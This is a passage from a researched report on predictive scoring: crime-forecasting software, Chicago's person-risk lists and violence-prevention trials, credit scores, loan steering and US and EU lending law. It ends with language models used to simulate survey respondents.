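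Semsar and colleagues also compared forecasting software with hot spots policing, which most critics had not done. In hot spots policing, the usual method in departments without the software, officers go to the places with the most recent crime. Over 300 simulated days in Baltimore, both methods produced feedback loops. The forecasting models were fairer and more accurate over that period, but their bias grew faster, so they might end up worse over several years. In some runs the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. A city therefore can't assume that another city's audit applies to it, or that dropping the software will end the feedback loop.

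### Whether place forecasts reduce crime

The Los Angeles trial is also the main evidence that place forecasts work. When officers spent an average amount of time in the boxes, crime fell by 7.4% on days when they used the algorithm's maps and 3.5% on days when they used the analysts' maps. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to programme evaluations, overstates the result by presenting the 7.4% as a statistically significant advantage over the analysts' maps. Brantingham and Mohler, who both worked on the original trial, write that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that crime fell more with the algorithm.

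*What Works in American Policing*, a review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that several of the trial's authors had a financial stake in PredPol. Tests by outsiders have been less favourable. RAND, a research organisation, ran a randomised evaluation of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. A low match rate is partly expected when the boxes are small and the forecasts cover a single shift, but officers who go to those boxes still find very little. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of place forecasts and found six that met its strongest standard of evidence.

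Forecasts may be more useful for checking on the police. In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals signature of enforcement bias in US cities* (2022), Rotaru and colleagues forecast crime in Chicago a week ahead for areas about 1,000 feet across, then used the model to study how enforcement responds when crime rises in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. In eight US cities, the pattern suggested that the response favours wealthier areas and draws resources away from poorer ones. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, which also covers Chicago, treats a forecast that is too high as a sign of potential over-policing of the ethnic groups who live in the neighbourhood, and one that is too low as a sign of potential under-policing.

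### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police began scoring individuals in 2012. The department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work, and researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models. The first five versions made up the Strategic Subject List, and a sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced it in January 2019.

The first version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim by counting how many people arrested with them later became homicide victims and, separately, how many people arrested with those co-arrestees did. In March 2013, after headquarters staff reviewed the ranking, the department sent district commanders a list of 426 people.

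*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this version for RAND. Commanders had received no specific guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers observed at the department's performance meetings, nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, one suggestion was to stop arresting people on the list for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer. Only one of the 22 districts ran a formal programme, in which the commander visited people together with a representative of a non-profit that coordinates services.

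The researchers compared people on the list with others who had similar arrest histories and risk scores but were not on it. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Officers were about 50% more likely to file a record of contact with them, and they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest, based on what the department told them, that officers investigating a shooting looked through the list for suspects.

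The arrest figure is uncertain. Police arrested 9 people on the list for shootings, against 5 in the matched group. Those counts alone give a ratio below two, so the rest of the reported ratio comes from the statistical adjustment. The failure to prevent shootings is also hard to interpret, because most people on the list got nothing that could have prevented one. It is clearer that commanders received a list of likely victims with no rule for how to act on it, and that most of them told officers to contact the people listed.

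### What the Inspector General found

By July 2018 the list held scores for 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the department scored everyone it had arrested at least once in the previous four years, including people arrested for non-violent misdemeanours. The department did not score shooting victims with no arrest record, because it assigned unique numbers only to people fingerprinted after an arrest. Later versions predicted whether someone would be "party to violence" within 18 months, as victim or offender, without distinguishing between the two.

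The department used these scores for opposite purposes:

- Its Custom Notification Program used them to help choose people to connect with social services.
- Its Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution Program, run with county prosecutors, could use them as one of ten criteria for choosing people to prosecute more heavily.
- Its gang strategy, which included operations against targeted gang members, treated the list as one of four technical components.

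Under the department's order, a person who had received a notification through the service programme could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. An officer's offer of help was therefore also a formal warning, and people could receive it because of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

Every sworn officer could see the scores, whether or not their work involved any of these programmes, and nobody monitored who viewed them. From March 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, so every agency that received the reports also got the scores. The Cook County Sheriff's Office got access through a data-sharing agreement, and the mayor's office and county prosecutors received scores too. Senior police staff nevertheless told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the scores.

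Some police did not understand what a score meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people on the list were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. An officer who believed the higher figures would take any score as a sign of gang membership, even a low score from a single arrest for a minor offence.

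The scores also went out of date. Each was meant to cover the next 18 months, but the department did not update them for nearly two and a half years, from August 2016 to January 2019. People who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, while people whose first arrest came after the last update had none.

Person scores can also create a feedback loop. The later versions of Chicago's list counted arrests for violence and weapons, whether or not a court convicted the person. If officers treat people on the list as suspects and arrest more of them, those arrests raise their scores at the next update. RAND evaluated only the first version, and the department was using the fifth by the time the evaluation came out. Nobody evaluated the second to fifth versions, so nobody has measured how strong this loop was in Chicago.

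The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. A few months later, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing, and several years after that the European Union prohibited some forecasts about individuals.

### Scores that lead only to enforcement

Chicago's list at least came with a service programme. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office flagged residents, including minors, as likely future offenders and repeatedly sent deputies to visit them and their families, often at night. The R Street Institute cites former deputies who said deputies were told to pressure people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office agreed to pay four residents $105,000 and acknowledged that the programme had violated constitutional rights.

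The US Border Patrol has applied a similar method to drivers. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency was monitoring millions of drivers nationwide. Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then alert local police, who may pull the driver over for something minor, such as speeding or tinted windows.

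People in Pasco County knew that deputies kept returning to their homes, so they had something to sue over. But a driver stopped for window tint has no reason to suspect that an algorithm was involved, and the paperwork may record only the traffic offence. The risk score can therefore stay as hidden from the driver as a campaign's decision to skip a voter is from that voter.

### Predicting victims instead of arrests

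*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for choosing people to receive social services, built with records from the same police department. Its training and test data covered 643,975 people who had at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the preceding 50 months. The model used 1,411 facts about each person, such as past arrests, injuries and the records of people involved in the same incidents, to estimate their risk of being shot in the next 18 months.

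They chose this outcome because arrests are a poor measure of who shoots people. In the first half of the 2010s, fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than 10% of its non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. A model trained on shooting arrests would partly predict whom police investigate, and there is no record of the true shooters to check it against. Records of victims are much more complete, since most victims seek medical care and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot wounds to police.

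Heller and colleagues tested the model on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018, after the periods used to train it. Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) were shot, which is 106 times the rate for the whole city. A programme that halved the risk for those 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person, by the usual estimates of what shootings cost society.

Predicting victims fixed the researchers' main concern, that police attention could inflate the scores of Black residents. Black people appear in the sample about four times as often as white people, although each group makes up roughly a third of the city. If their scores had been inflated, fewer Black people would have been shot than the model predicted. Instead, the predictions were accurate on average for Black, white and Hispanic people, with some overestimation for Hispanic people at the highest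 scores.

The model still can't score people unknown to the police. A third of the city's 4,244 shooting victims in the test period had no score. Among Black male victims, 78% had one, compared with half or fewer in every other group. A calibrated model can also rank people wrongly, since a group's average can be right while the wrong members of the group get the highest scores. If a city offered services to the 4,244 people with the highest scores, it would reach mostly young Black men and almost no women, and would probably miss many victims of domestic shootings.

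Predicting victims does not by itself determine what happens to the people on the list. The first version of the Strategic Subject List predicted victims, and officers apparently still used it to look for suspects. Heller and colleagues argue against using their own model for policing because they have no evidence that people at risk of being shot are likely to shoot others, and because most people with the highest scores will not be shot. An unneeded place in a job programme wastes money but seldom harms the person who gets it, whereas an unneeded police stop can do lasting damage.

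Keeping the full model secret would do little to prevent that use. An ordinary regression on ten facts per person found 419 victims among its top 4,244 people, compared with the full model's 486. Any police department with similar records and a competent analyst could build the simpler version.

### The READI trial

A randomised trial had already used a related model to help choose people for services. READI Chicago offered men 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they practised noticing and changing the thoughts that lead to violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 2,456 men to an offer of the programme or to a control group that could seek help elsewhere. A model built on police data identified some of the men, outreach workers identified others, and a smaller number came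 from prisons and jails. The model predicted whether a man would be a victim of gun violence or be arrested for it, so, unlike the later model from Heller and colleagues, it did not avoid the problem with arrests.

The researchers did not give the police information about the men. Community organisations received publicly available details, found the men and invited them to join, which could take months. Of the men offered a place, 55% attended at least one day.

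Both the model and the outreach workers found men at very high risk. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. The results below compare men who took part with similar men in the control group. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect. The p-values for the separate outcomes are adjusted because the researchers tested several.

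| Outcome over 20 months | Change among participants | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index of serious violence (the main outcome) | −0.049 standard deviations | 0.26 |
| Shooting and homicide arrests | −65% | 0.13 |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | −12% | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violent crime | +11% | 0.7 |
| Estimated social cost of crime and violence | about −50% | 0.03 |
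| Outreach referrals only: combined index | −0.13 standard deviations | 0.03 |
| Outreach referrals only: shooting and homicide arrests | −79% | 0.03 |
| Outreach referrals only: shooting and homicide victimisations | −43% | 0.08 |

The trial found no detectable effect on the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. They estimated a saving in social costs of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, which looks better than the main result because it gives much more weight to shootings and homicides. That estimate depends heavily on a fall in arrests for those crimes that was not statistically significant after adjustment. Chicago police made an arrest in only 26% of homicides and 5% of non-fatal shootings in 2016, so even a real fall in arrests would reflect only a small part of the violence.

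Bhatt and colleagues had also planned to analyse the results by who had referred each man. The men referred by outreach workers did clearly better, and within that group the gains came from those the model also rated as high risk. The researchers think that people and the model may work better together than either alone. That is plausible because an outreach worker can judge whether a man is ready to change his life, which arrest records don't show. But the finding about risk came from exploratory analysis, and another trial would need to confirm it.

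The pandemic also weakened the test because, as the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) notes, it reduced the sample and disrupted the programme. The researchers had aimed for 3,000 men, and from March 2020 the therapy moved online and the paid work stopped for several months. A smaller or less consistent programme makes a real effect harder to detect, so the null result on the main index does not rule out a modest benefit. A city deciding whether to fund a similar programme therefore has good evidence that a score can find men in great danger, but much weaker evidence about how to keep them safe.

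## How credit scores widen lending and steer costly loans

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. In the United States, private credit bureaus collect records of people's loans and payments and sell reports and scores to lenders. Since 1970 a federal law has limited who can obtain these records and for what purposes. A lender that turns someone down must send a notice explaining why, so a refused loan leaves much more evidence than a skipped vote reminder or a traffic stop set off by an algorithm. The law does much less about lenders that look for people with low scores to sell them expensive loans.

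### From repayment odds to points

The developer of a credit score labels several years of past loans as good or bad, often counting a loan as bad once a payment is 90 days late. A regression then relates these outcomes to credit bureau records from when the borrower applied, such as missed payments, debts and the age of the oldest account. It estimates the odds of repayment, the chance that a person repays divided by the chance that they default. At odds of 30 to 1, one borrower in 31 defaults, or 3.2%.

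Developers convert the odds into points with the formula

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The developer picks a score for one level of odds and decides how many points should double the odds. Suppose that 600 stands for odds of 30 to 1 and that every 20 points doubles them. The factor is then 20 / ln 2, or 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or 501.9. A borrower with odds of 15 to 1 gets 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 15 = 580.

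The logarithm lets the developer add up points for separate facts about a person. If a missed payment halves the odds of repayment, it lowers the score by 20 points, whatever the score was before. The same drop adds much more risk for people who already had low scores. A fall from 600 to 580 raises the chance of default from 3.2% to 6.3%, while a fall from 540 to 520 raises it from 21% to 35%.

Another developer could assign a score of 700 to the same odds of repayment, so a score means little without its scale. A recession can also lower the odds at every score, even if the ranking of borrowers stays accurate. Data on past loans leave out the applicants whom lenders refused, so developers don't know whether those people would have repaid, much as police files lack the crimes that nobody recorded.

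### One score, two lenders

Suppose a bank and a high-cost lender each consider a $1,000 loan. The bank earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is p, the bank's expected profit is 100(1 − p) − 600p, which is positive when p is below 100/700, or 14.3%. The high-cost lender earns $600 in interest and fees if the borrower repays and also loses $600 on a default, so it expects a profit when p is below 600/1,200, or 50%. On the scale above, the bank will lend to people who score about 554 or more, and the high-cost lender to those who score about 502 or more.

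| Score | Chance of default | Bank's expected profit | High-cost lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.2% | $77 | $561 |
| 580 | 6.3% | $56 | $525 |
| 560 | 11.8% | $18 | $459 |
| 540 | 21.1% | −$47 | $347 |
| 520 | 34.8% | −$143 | $183 |
| 500 | 51.6% | −$261 | −$19 |

The bank refuses everyone who scores between 502 and 554, and the high-cost lender would pay for a list of their names. The lender would earn even more from people with higher scores, but they can usually borrow from the bank for $100. Its likely customers are therefore the people the bank turns down and anyone who doesn't realise the bank would accept them.

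Steering means selling borrowers an expensive loan when they qualify for a cheaper one. A company that offers both makes $56 from a borrower with a score of 580 if it sells the cheaper loan and $525 if it sells the expensive one. A more accurate score would not remove this incentive, and it would help the company find the safest borrowers to overcharge.

In general, a lender breaks even when the chance of default equals gain / (gain + loss), so collecting fees early raises the default rate it can tolerate by reducing its loss. If the high-cost lender has already taken $400 in fees by the time a borrower defaults, it loses only $200, and its break-even default rate rises to 600 / (600 + 200), or 75%. It can then profit even when most of its borrowers default.

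The example assumes that price doesn't affect repayment, which favours the high-cost lender, because $1,600 is harder to pay back than $1,100. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the expensive loan does harm. Someone who scores 540 and needs a car repair to keep a job may be better off with a $600 charge than with no loan. That depends on what they would have done without the loan, which a repayment score doesn't estimate.

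### Lending to people with thin files

A thin credit file holds too few records for a reliable score, which can exclude people who would repay. Suppose 100 applicants have thin files, and half have a 5% chance of default and half a 25% chance. If the bureau can't tell them apart, each appears to have a 15% chance of default, and the bank refuses all 100. The bank could lend to the safer 50 if rent payments or bank records separated the two halves.

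More data can also cause some people to be refused loans. If the riskier half had a 19% chance of default, the average would be 12%, and the bank would lend to everyone. If new data then let the bank tell the two halves apart, it would refuse the 50 riskier people it had been accepting.

In the United States, noisy scores seem to do more to keep people out. In a 2021 study, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that widely used scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by about half. The estimate comes from a model of how lenders behave, because nobody has given all borrowers equally full files.

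Some lenders fill the gap with alternative data, meaning records from outside the credit system, such as mobile-money transfers, utility payments and phone use. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the World Bank's private-sector arm, mapped 448 firms that score people this way. Eshandi, a lender based in Zambia, automatically approves very small loans when an applicant's score from mobile-money data is above 0.9, and it has made nearly one million loans to women. Kaleidofin in India has arranged more than seven million loans, largely to women. Fully automatic lending like Eshandi's is still rare, and many firms use fixed rules or combine them with a model.

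These large numbers count loans, not people who gained from them. Singhal and ElShazly rely on interviews, published company information and data from two lenders, with no comparison group of similar people who lacked access to the loans. They found that women at Eshandi score slightly higher than men and are more likely to get repeat loans. They attribute this to steady repayment, but repeat borrowing can also mean that people need a new loan to cover the last one. Singhal and ElShazly also acknowledge that gains for women are "largely incidental", since most of the models ignore gender, and only 12% of the firms mention women in their public material.

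### When shopping data reveals who someone is

New data can make a score more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. In *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, Lee and Yang (2024) studied 30,005 credit card holders whose card company belonged to the same conglomerate as a supermarket chain. A model that used only ordinary records, such as income and credit score, was about 2.3% less accurate for women than for men. They then added supermarket purchases one product category at a time, for 410 categories, and measured how the gap changed.

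The best category of purchase data reduced the accuracy gap between men and women by 142%, making the model more accurate for women than for men. The worst widened the gap by 70%. Lee and Yang attribute the spread to how much a purchase indicates about repayment for each sex and how well it reveals the customer's sex. A purchase that reveals sex can serve as a proxy, a variable that stands in for one the model doesn't have. If only women buy sanitary products, a model that isn't given customers' sex can still learn a separate pattern for women from those purchases.

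A proxy is therefore not always harmful, and removing every variable that correlates with sex could make predictions for women worse. The study covers only people who already had a card, 86% of them men, so it can't show how supermarket data would affect people whom lenders had refused. Women in this sample defaulted slightly more often than men (9.7% against 8.0%), the reverse of what Singhal and ElShazly heard from most of their firms, so a lender can't assume that a result about women in one market holds in another.

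The same problem arises with race. US lenders may not use it in a decision, but a borrower's neighbourhood, surname or college can indicate it fairly well. But proxies may not be the main reason newer models treat groups differently. Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared simple and machine learning models on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the machine learning models. They attributed the difference primarily to these models' greater flexibility in fitting risk, and much less to their ability to predict a borrower's race, so removing the proxies would leave most of the difference in place.

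Most lenders outside the mortgage market are not allowed to ask an applicant's race, so regulators have also used a proxy, estimating race from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many lenders that aren't banks, now calls the method "dodgy" in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, partly because critics report high error rates for minorities. Those errors are a good reason for caution about any single case, but without this method or something like it, nobody outside a car-loan company can check whether its prices differ by race.

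### Selling expensive loans

The best-documented steering happened in mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Countrywide Financial, then one of the largest US mortgage lenders, agreed in 2011 to pay $335 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees and rates than similar white borrowers. The department also alleged that Countrywide had given more than 10,000 of them subprime loans, which are costlier and meant for risky borrowers, when white borrowers with similar credit profiles got ordinary loans.

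If the allegations were right, this harm came from loan officers and brokers using their discretion to depart from what a borrower's credit record justified, not from the scores. A lender that stuck to its scores would have treated those 10,000 people better.

In the National Consumer Law Center press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) reports that Black women are 256% more likely than white men to receive subprime loans. He gives no date for the figure and does not say whether the borrowers had similar credit scores, so it is weak evidence of steering today. He also cites a New York attorney general's report, which found that lenders refused applicants of colour more often in 2023, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size.

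Other lenders choose customers by how they are likely to behave. The economists Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar studied mailed credit card offers and found that issuers sent less-educated people more offers with a low starting rate and high fees later.

In 2012 the FTC alleged that Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, had sold more than 17,000 lists of people who were late on their mortgages. One buyer resold them to firms that pitched debt relief and loan modifications to people in financial distress. Equifax and the buyers paid about $1.6 million in total.

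### Who may obtain a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allowed the FTC to act against Equifax. The Act also contains the oldest working access control on scores of this kind. An access control is a rule or technical barrier that determines who can obtain a model or its scores, and in what form. A bureau may supply a report, or a score based on one, only for a permissible purpose listed in the Act. These purposes include deciding on credit the person has applied for, reviewing an existing account, underwriting insurance and, with the person's written permission, hiring, though some states restrict the use of reports and scores in hiring.

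A credit bureau's new customers must identify themselves, state their purposes and certify that they will use the reports for nothing else. The bureau must make reasonable efforts to verify this. Obtaining a report under false pretences is a crime, and people can sue over violations.

Ordinary advertising is not a permissible purpose for obtaining credit reports. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an FTC order that stopped the credit bureau TransUnion from selling lists for general marketing. The main exception is the prescreened offer, for which a lender can ask a bureau for a list of everyone who meets certain criteria, such as a score between 620 and 680, without their consent. The lender must send everyone on the list a firm offer of credit and honour it if they still meet the criteria. Anyone can opt out of these lists.

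Prescreening can bring a first credit card to someone who would never have applied. But the Act requires only that the offer be firm, and a firm offer can still be expensive. In the two-lender example, the high-cost lender can lawfully buy the names of people who score between 502 and 554, as long as it will actually lend to them at $600. Courts require the offer to have some value to the consumer, but not much. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Chicago let a woman sue over a mailing that guaranteed as little as $300 towards a car from one dealer, reasoning that an offer with no real value to the consumer doesn't count as a firm offer.

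When a lender refuses an application, the Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 require it to state the specific reasons, usually within 30 days of a completed application. If it used a credit report, it must name the bureau and disclose the score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete what it can't verify. These rights matter because errors are common. In an FTC study released in 2013, one person in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance.

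Borrowers who get bad terms have a weaker right. A lender that uses a credit report to give someone materially worse terms than it gives many of its other customers must tell that person, or give all applicants their scores. Because the comparison covers only the lender's own customers, a lender that charges everybody $600 does not have to send this notice, even if a bank might have lent to its customers for $100.

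### ChoicePoint

This system is weakest where a bureau has to trust what its customers say about themselves. ChoicePoint, a data broker that Equifax had spun off, disclosed in February 2005 that it had sold records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as small businesses. It later raised the number to 163,000. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had approved applicants despite obvious warning signs, such as mail drops in place of business addresses. The agency counted at least 800 victims of identity theft.

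In 2006 ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million for the victims. The settlement required it to check that its customers were real businesses, including by visiting some of them, and to audit how they used the reports. An outside auditor had to review its security every two years for 20 years. The criminals had obtained reports by falsely certifying a permissible purpose, and the settlement did not change the list of those purposes.

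In 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and left it off for four months. During that time an intruder searched the records of 13,750 people. The company paid a further $275,000.

The public learned of the original sale largely because a California law made companies tell residents when someone had obtained their data. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, since no other state had such a law. Most states adopted one within a few years. Without the California law, victims probably could not have connected a fraudulent loan to a sale by a company few of them had heard of.

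### Sales of mortgage inquiries

Until March 2026, when a lender checked a mortgage applicant's credit, the check triggered an alert, and the bureau could also sell the applicant's details to competing lenders as a "trigger lead". *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Amends FCRA*, a note by the law firm Hunton, describes how this happened without the applicant's knowledge and could lead to a flood of offers. Buyers could choose people by age and credit score range, according to *Putting the Brakes on Mortgage Trigger Leads*, a post by a company that sells credit reports to lenders.

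All of this was legal as prescreening, and a competitor's call could lead a borrower to a cheaper loan. But the calls came during a stressful purchase, from strangers who seemed to know about it, and sellers of costly loans could use the score range to pick out the applicants with the fewest alternatives.

The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which President Trump signed in September 2025, still requires the buyer of a trigger lead to make a firm offer. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Inside the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act* (2025), the buyer now also needs the applicant's documented authorisation, unless it originated the applicant's current mortgage, services that mortgage, or is a bank or credit union where the applicant has an account. The Act took effect on 5 March 2026, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Trigger Lead Restrictions Begin As Homebuyers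 Privacy Protection Act Takes Effect* (2026).

Mondaq's *The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act* notes that the new limit appears to cover only residential mortgages, so bureaus can apparently still sell the information that someone has applied for a car loan or a credit card. Lenders can also still buy prescreened lists of people with low scores who haven't applied for anything. Bureaus bear the main duty, but they have to rely on a buyer's assurance that the applicant consented, and that kind of assurance failed at ChoicePoint.

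### US rules on unintended discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, included an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the rule without meaning to discriminate if a practice disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender could not justify it. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. The test was well suited to credit scores because a model can produce a gap between groups that nobody intended.

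The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, removed the test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. The summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposed. The agency adopted the rule as proposed, and it took effect on 21 July.

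The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. Rouzer notes that the old version had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when opening branches or advertising. That version was one of very few legal limits on whom lenders could leave out when seeking customers.

Under the rule, lenders can run special purpose credit programmes for groups that have had trouble getting loans, but they may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). A lender that finds its score is too noisy for Black applicants can still buy better data about everyone, but it can't set up a programme for Black applicants.

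Evidence of steering will also be harder to get. A separate CFPB rule, issued on 1 May, dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on loans to small businesses. An outsider would need both to look for steering. The agency argued that collecting them would raise the cost of credit and might reduce its supply.

The FTC has since adopted the same reading of the Act, and its statement gives the most detailed argument for the change. The FTC argues that nearly every policy affects groups differently, so the theory lets enforcement agencies choose whom to accuse. It also argues that lenders can protect themselves only by balancing outcomes by race, which it says is itself discriminatory. It will continue to bring cases of intentional discrimination, and it notes that courts have long experience in exposing neutral-looking policies adopted as a pretext for discrimination.

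Pretext cases work when someone had a motive to hide. They don't reach a developer who adds supermarket data because it improves overall accuracy and never checks how it affects women. The FTC is right that a gap alone proves little, as the higher default rate among women in Lee and Yang's sample suggests. But the effects test let lenders justify the practice, and a lender with a demonstrably accurate score had a reasonable chance of succeeding. Without the test, developers have less reason to look for a gap.

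Courts have not yet settled the matter. Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, notes that they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, so the rule stays in effect while the parties file arguments until January 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may win there because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October.

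Mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its rules on disparate impact, but the court precedents stand regardless, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains. States can also act. California's legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement there, according to Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

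### SCHUFA and the European rules

European law focuses on the decision about a person rather than the sale of the record. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and national laws that include safeguards. A credit bureau could argue that it only supplies a number and the bank makes the decision.

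After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, for the data behind her score and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

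The German court had also pointed to a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, it would owe the applicant an explanation but wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her nothing. The ruling closes the gap by placing duties on the party that built the score, even though another party applies the action rule. However, whether a bureau is making a "decision" depends on how strongly each bank relies on its scores, which the bureau doesn't control and can't easily find out.

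The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception. The German statute bars lenders from using a score based on address data alone, which is an unusually direct rule against one proxy. But the German court doubted that the statute was enough, because it regulates how scores are used and not how they are calculated. In February 2025 the CJEU went further in an Austrian case about a woman who was refused a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

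A new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds rules specific to lending. According to the European Parliament's summary, applicants can ask for a person to intervene when a lender assesses them automatically, and lenders may not use social networks as a source. Global Relay, a compliance publisher, says applicants also have a right to a comprehensible explanation of the assessment. These rights help people who apply and get a bad answer, but someone who accepts an expensive loan that a lender chose to advertise to them has no refusal to challenge.

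The EU's AI Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. The resulting duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

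## Language models that simulate how groups will behave

A turnout, police or credit score predicts one outcome, which its developer chooses before training. A language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can be asked about many outcomes. A user can describe a person and ask how they would vote or whether they would take an expensive loan, then change the description or the question and ask again. Repeating this for hundreds of invented people produces results that look like an opinion poll. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, sellers call this synthetic sampling, silicon sampling or creating synthetic audiences.

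### What goes into a simulated person

Simulated respondents can be based on very brief descriptions. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), each respondent is a single prompt that gives an American adult's gender, age band, region and education, followed by the survey questions. The researchers drew the four attributes independently to match national totals for each, so the panel has about the right share of older people and of graduates, but not necessarily of older graduates.

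*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares several levels of detail in the information a language model is given. At the lowest, the model gets only the question and estimates percentages for the whole country. At higher levels, it gets one real person's age, sex, ethnicity, education and politics, which still describe only a type of person. The last levels describe an individual, through a summary of that person's earlier survey answers or passages the person wrote.

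Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on records of what people answered or chose. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model matched the spread of human answers 36% better than before fine-tuning.

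### Centaur

Centaur is a fine-tuned model of how people make choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They rewrote each session as plain text, including the instructions, each choice and its result.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, and added new parameters equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training changed only the new parameters and counted errors only on the words that recorded a human choice. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

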